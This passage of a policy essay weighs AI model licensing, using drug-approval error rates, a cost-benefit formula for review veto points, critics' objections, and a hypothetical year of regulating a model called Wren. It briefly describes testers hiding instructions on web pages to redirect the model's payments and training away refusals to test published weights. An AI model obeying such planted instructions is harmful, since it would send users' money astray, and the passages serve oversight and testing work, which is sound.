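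Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate c₂, the harm per patient of wrongly rejecting a drug, by adding a disease's yearly deaths to a measure of the disability it causes, then dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died from it. c₂ is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which has better treatments. They set c₁, the harm per patient of wrongly approving a drug, at 0.07 for every drug, based on national data about harm from medical treatment. Wrongly rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as wrongly approving one.

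Isakov and colleagues estimate that regulators should accept a 23.9 to 27.8 percent chance of approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer. For prostate cancer, their figure is 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the usual standard.

The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In the working paper, the best error rate for a pancreatic cancer drug rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent if the assumed chance that the drug works rises from 50 to 60 percent. The general conclusion that the right standard depends on the harm from each error is much more secure.

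A more severe disease is a reason to be more lenient with a drug, because patients have more to lose from a refusal, but a more severe possible harm from AI is usually a reason to be stricter, because a wrong approval does more damage. AI reviewers also have to estimate how often their tests give the wrong result, because they lack the well-understood error rates that drug reviewers get from a randomized trial.

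### A test for a single veto point

Similar reasoning can help decide whether to have a veto point at all. It is worth having when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *D* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous
- *d* is the chance that the review detects the danger
- *H* is the harm that a refusal would avert
- *D* is the cost of delaying every model for review
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the review refuses a safe model
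- *V* is the value lost by a wrong refusal

Suppose that 2 percent of models are dangerous, the review detects half of them, and each correct refusal averts 1,000 units of harm. The expected benefit per model reviewed is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10. If delay causes 3 units of harm, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, and a wrong refusal causes 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 3 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 100, or 7.9, so the veto point is worth having. If the review detects only 30 percent of dangerous models, the benefit falls to 6 while the harm stays at 7.9, and the veto point does more harm than good.

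These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has reliable estimates for frontier models. But they show that a review can be a bad idea even if the danger is real and reviewers catch almost a third of it. In this example, reviewers need to catch at least 39.5 percent for the review to be worthwhile.

A second review is harder to justify than the first. If half the dangerous models fail the first review, only about 1.1 percent of the models that pass it are dangerous. An independent second review with the same costs and detection rate would have a benefit of 5.3 and a cost of about 7.9. It would be worth adding only if it had lower costs or were better at finding what the first review missed. This is a reason to test for different faults at different stages.

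*H* should include only the harm that this refusal would prevent. If another developer will publish an equally dangerous model in three months, a refusal prevents at most three months of harm. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the most restrictive response just because someone can imagine a catastrophe. They say that anyone who considers the worst outcome should also consider how people would respond to it.

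A regulator can also use the formula to set the pass mark. A stricter mark usually catches more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. The table shows the net benefit for three invented marks, with *p*, *D* and *V* kept the same.

| Pass mark | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net benefit if *H* = 1,000 | Net benefit if *H* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 2% | 3.0 | 35.0 |
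| Middle | 50% | 5% | 2.1 | 42.1 |
| Strict | 70% | 15% | −3.7 | 52.3 |

The lenient mark is best at the lower level of harm, which might apply to an online service that the developer can shut down, while the strict mark is best at the higher level, which might apply to published weights.

A regulator could estimate its reviewers' detection rate by training some models to have a hidden dangerous ability and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could estimate their false-alarm rate by submitting older models that have caused no serious harm. The true detection rate would probably be lower than the estimate, because the test would cover only dangers that somebody thought to plant.

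The formula leaves out one important benefit. A developer that expects a serious review may fix a dangerous model before submitting it, and that success would not be recorded as a refusal.

### What critics of AI licensing say

Most critics argue that AI licensing would cost more than its supporters expect, and some doubt that reviewers could detect much danger. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made several of these arguments in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They noted that developers update AI systems weekly or daily, which would make many audits obsolete before they were finished. They also warned that formal audits would create veto points that opponents of AI could use to slow it down.

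*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), from Chilson's newsletter, cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers, a type of heart drug, caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. The Center for Data Innovation notes that safety reviews of new aircraft are also slow, taking five to nine years.

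These objections are strong against a full review of every update, but weaker against a 30-day review of a few major models with faster treatment for updates. The 10 to 15 years also includes the laboratory research and trials needed to develop a drug, and the FDA's final decision usually takes about a year.

Licensing could also protect large companies from competition. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that established developers can afford compliance costs that would keep startups out. A $5 million review, for example, would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion project but 25 percent to that of a $20 million one. Thierer and Chilson add that leading companies would help write the rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs.

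A regulator could reduce this problem by exempting small training runs and paying for the tests itself. But a startup could cheaply turn another company's published weights into a dangerous model, so exempting it would leave a large gap. The regulator might have to test the startup's model at public expense.

Critics also doubt that officials could set fair standards. Thierer and Chilson say there is no scientifically correct way to rank values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) replies that hacking is easier to judge, because a model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't, but accepts that tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are more contested. A regulator could limit its vetoes to dangers whose tests have published pass marks, but that would exclude some serious dangers until researchers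 had better tests.

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that officials could also use a veto to punish companies they dislike. Londoño says the government based its June 2026 order against Anthropic on verbal evidence, although the company had worked with officials to test the model. Anthropic then had to negotiate privately to get the order lifted.

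Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, but he thinks a process created by Congress would at least require public reasons and a chance to appeal, and he considers the current arrangement worse in some ways. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Clear rules would not stop every abuse, since a company could win its appeal only after its model was out of date. Short deadlines for both the regulator and the court would help.

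Lyons prefers to rely on companies' judgment, backed by lawsuits. He notes that Anthropic held back Mythos before any government order. He thinks AI behavior is too unpredictable for officials to certify, so approval would give a false sense of security. If he is right about how little the tests can detect, the formula supports his position.

A voluntary system can't stop a developer that refuses to take part, as Just Security points out. Lawsuits work best when a court can compensate the victims, which may be impossible after a catastrophe. A country can use both approval and liability, which Carpenter and Ezell note already operate together in many industries.

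Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described a different problem to DFD, a Politico newsletter. She said that barriers to release would do nothing about the risks from internal use and would extend the period when only the developer could study its most advanced models. A release veto should therefore have a short deadline, and a separate review should come before internal use.

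### A year of decisions for one model

Suppose Congress has created an AI regulator, and a developer called Harrow plans a new model family, Wren. Harrow's board has a safety committee with outside members, and executives can't approve anything the committee has refused. The table shows how the reviews might work over one year.

| Step | Evidence | Review and deadline | Who decides | Result of silence | Rollback plan |
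|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start training (January) | Training plan, forecast of abilities, security inspection, rules for stopping | Default-permit, 30 days | Regulator | Training can start | Stop the run and lock or delete saved copies |
| Deploy internally (May) | Tests on isolated computers, list of permissions, monitoring plan | Affirmative approval, 14 days | Safety committee | Wren stays isolated | Cut off access and recheck the code Wren wrote |
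| Release online (July) | Full test results, reports from internal use, four-week customer trial | Affirmative approval, 30 days | Regulator | Wren stays unreleased | Switch customers back to Harrow's older model |
| Publish weights (November) | Tests with safeguards removed, three months of online use, comparison with published models | Affirmative approval, 45 days | Regulator | Weights stay private | None possible |
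| Major update | New tests of whatever changed | Affirmative approval, 14 days | Regulator | Old version stays | Restore the old version within 24 hours |
| Moderate update | Scores compared with the approved version | Default-permit, 5 working days | Safety committee | Update goes live | Restore the old version within 24 hours |
| Minor update | Entry in a log that the regulator can read | No advance review | Harrow's release manager | Does not apply | Restore the old version within 24 hours |

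The regulator can't test Wren before training, so it reviews only what it can judge from plans and an inspection. It might object because thieves could easily copy the weights, or because Harrow has not said which checkpoint results would make it stop. A default-permit review is enough here, since Wren can do nothing when training begins and Harrow can stop the run later.

Internal deployment needs explicit approval because Wren could start changing Harrow's systems on its first day. The safety committee can decide faster than the regulator because it already has access to the evidence. It must send the regulator a copy of its decision. In June the committee also decides, under the same rules, whether to allow the customer trial.

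At general release, Wren can't go on the market until the regulator approves it, so a slow or hostile regulator could block it without ever explaining why. If the regulator misses its deadline, it must publish the reason, and Harrow can ask a court to order a decision, though the court can't approve Wren in the regulator's place.

The regulator can also order an emergency hold at any stage. The hold takes effect immediately, even if Harrow appeals, but it expires after 14 days unless a court extends it. Officials must give Harrow written reasons within two days. These rules would let the government act as fast as it did in June 2026 without making a company bargain to get its product back.

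The reviews after training (for internal deployment, the customer trial and general release) take at most 58 days in total, just over half the 3.6 months that the leading time horizon took to double in late 2026. Harrow can shorten the wait by preparing the July application during the customer trial.

### Three updates to Wren

Harrow releases Wren online on August 1. The approved version completes 40 percent of a fixed set of hacking tasks and refuses 98 percent of dangerous test requests. The regulator uses these scores to classify updates. An update is major if it does any of the following:

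- raises the hacking score more than 5 percentage points above the approved version's score
- lowers the refusal rate more than 1 point below the approved version's rate
- gives Wren a new kind of access to outside systems

Any other change to the weights or the system prompt is a moderate update, unless it only tightens a safeguard. Harrow treats tightening as a minor update, like a change that affects only speed or cost, and can do it without waiting. The August scores remain the standard until Wren passes another full review.

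In September, Harrow retrains Wren to handle spreadsheets better. The hacking score rises to 43 percent and the refusal rate stays the same, so Harrow files a moderate update. The safety committee sees no problem and lets the deadline pass. The new version goes live after five working days.

In October, Harrow wants to let Wren make payments for customers. The weights don't change, but this is a major update because Wren would gain a new kind of access. The regulator's testers hide instructions on web pages to trick Wren into sending money to the wrong account. They succeed in 6 of 200 attempts, or 3 percent. The published limit is 1 percent, so the regulator refuses the update.

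Harrow adds a step that requires the customer to confirm each payment, then applies again. This time the testers fail in all 300 attempts. If the true success rate were 1 percent, they would have only about a 5 percent chance of failing every time (0.99³⁰⁰). Real attackers may find tricks that the testers didn't try, so the regulator approves the update with a limit of $100 per payment.

In November, Harrow retrains Wren on long programming jobs, and the hacking score rises to 47 percent. The engineers compare this with the September version's 43 percent and report a gain of 4 points, which would make the update moderate. They should have compared it with the approved version's 40 percent, a gain of 7 points, which makes the update major. The safety committee checks the engineers' subtraction but not their baseline, and the update goes live.

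A weekly check reveals the error four days later. Independent evaluators run the same hacking tasks on the live service every week and compare the results with the August scores. They report the 7-point gain to Harrow and the regulator at the same time. Under the rules, Harrow must restore the previous version within 24 hours, even if it disputes the result.

Harrow then files the change as a major update and searches its records for customers who used the new version for hacking. The regulator rechecks Harrow's earlier filings for the same mistake. It also treats Harrow's next three moderate updates as major, which gives the company a reason to classify changes carefully.

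The weekly check needs enough tasks to be reliable. With only 100 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a 7-point difference, but with 2,000 that would be very unlikely. The check also covers only the abilities it measures, so if the same retraining had made Wren better at manipulating people, the evaluators would have missed it. The first sign might have been customer complaints or something odd in the conversation records. The regulator would then need to add a test for manipulation and apply it to later versions.

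Harrow also applies in November to publish the weights of Wren's August version. The regulator's testers train away the model's refusals and train it further on hacking, which raises its score from 40 to 55 percent. The best model already available to download reaches 44 percent after the same training. Harrow's misclassified update adds to the concern, because it showed that ordinary retraining could raise the score without anyone trying to build a hacking tool.

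The regulator rejects Harrow's application in December and tells the affected software companies which weaknesses Wren can exploit. Harrow can apply again once those companies have fixed the weaknesses, or once other published models have caught up with Wren, since a refusal would then prevent less harm.
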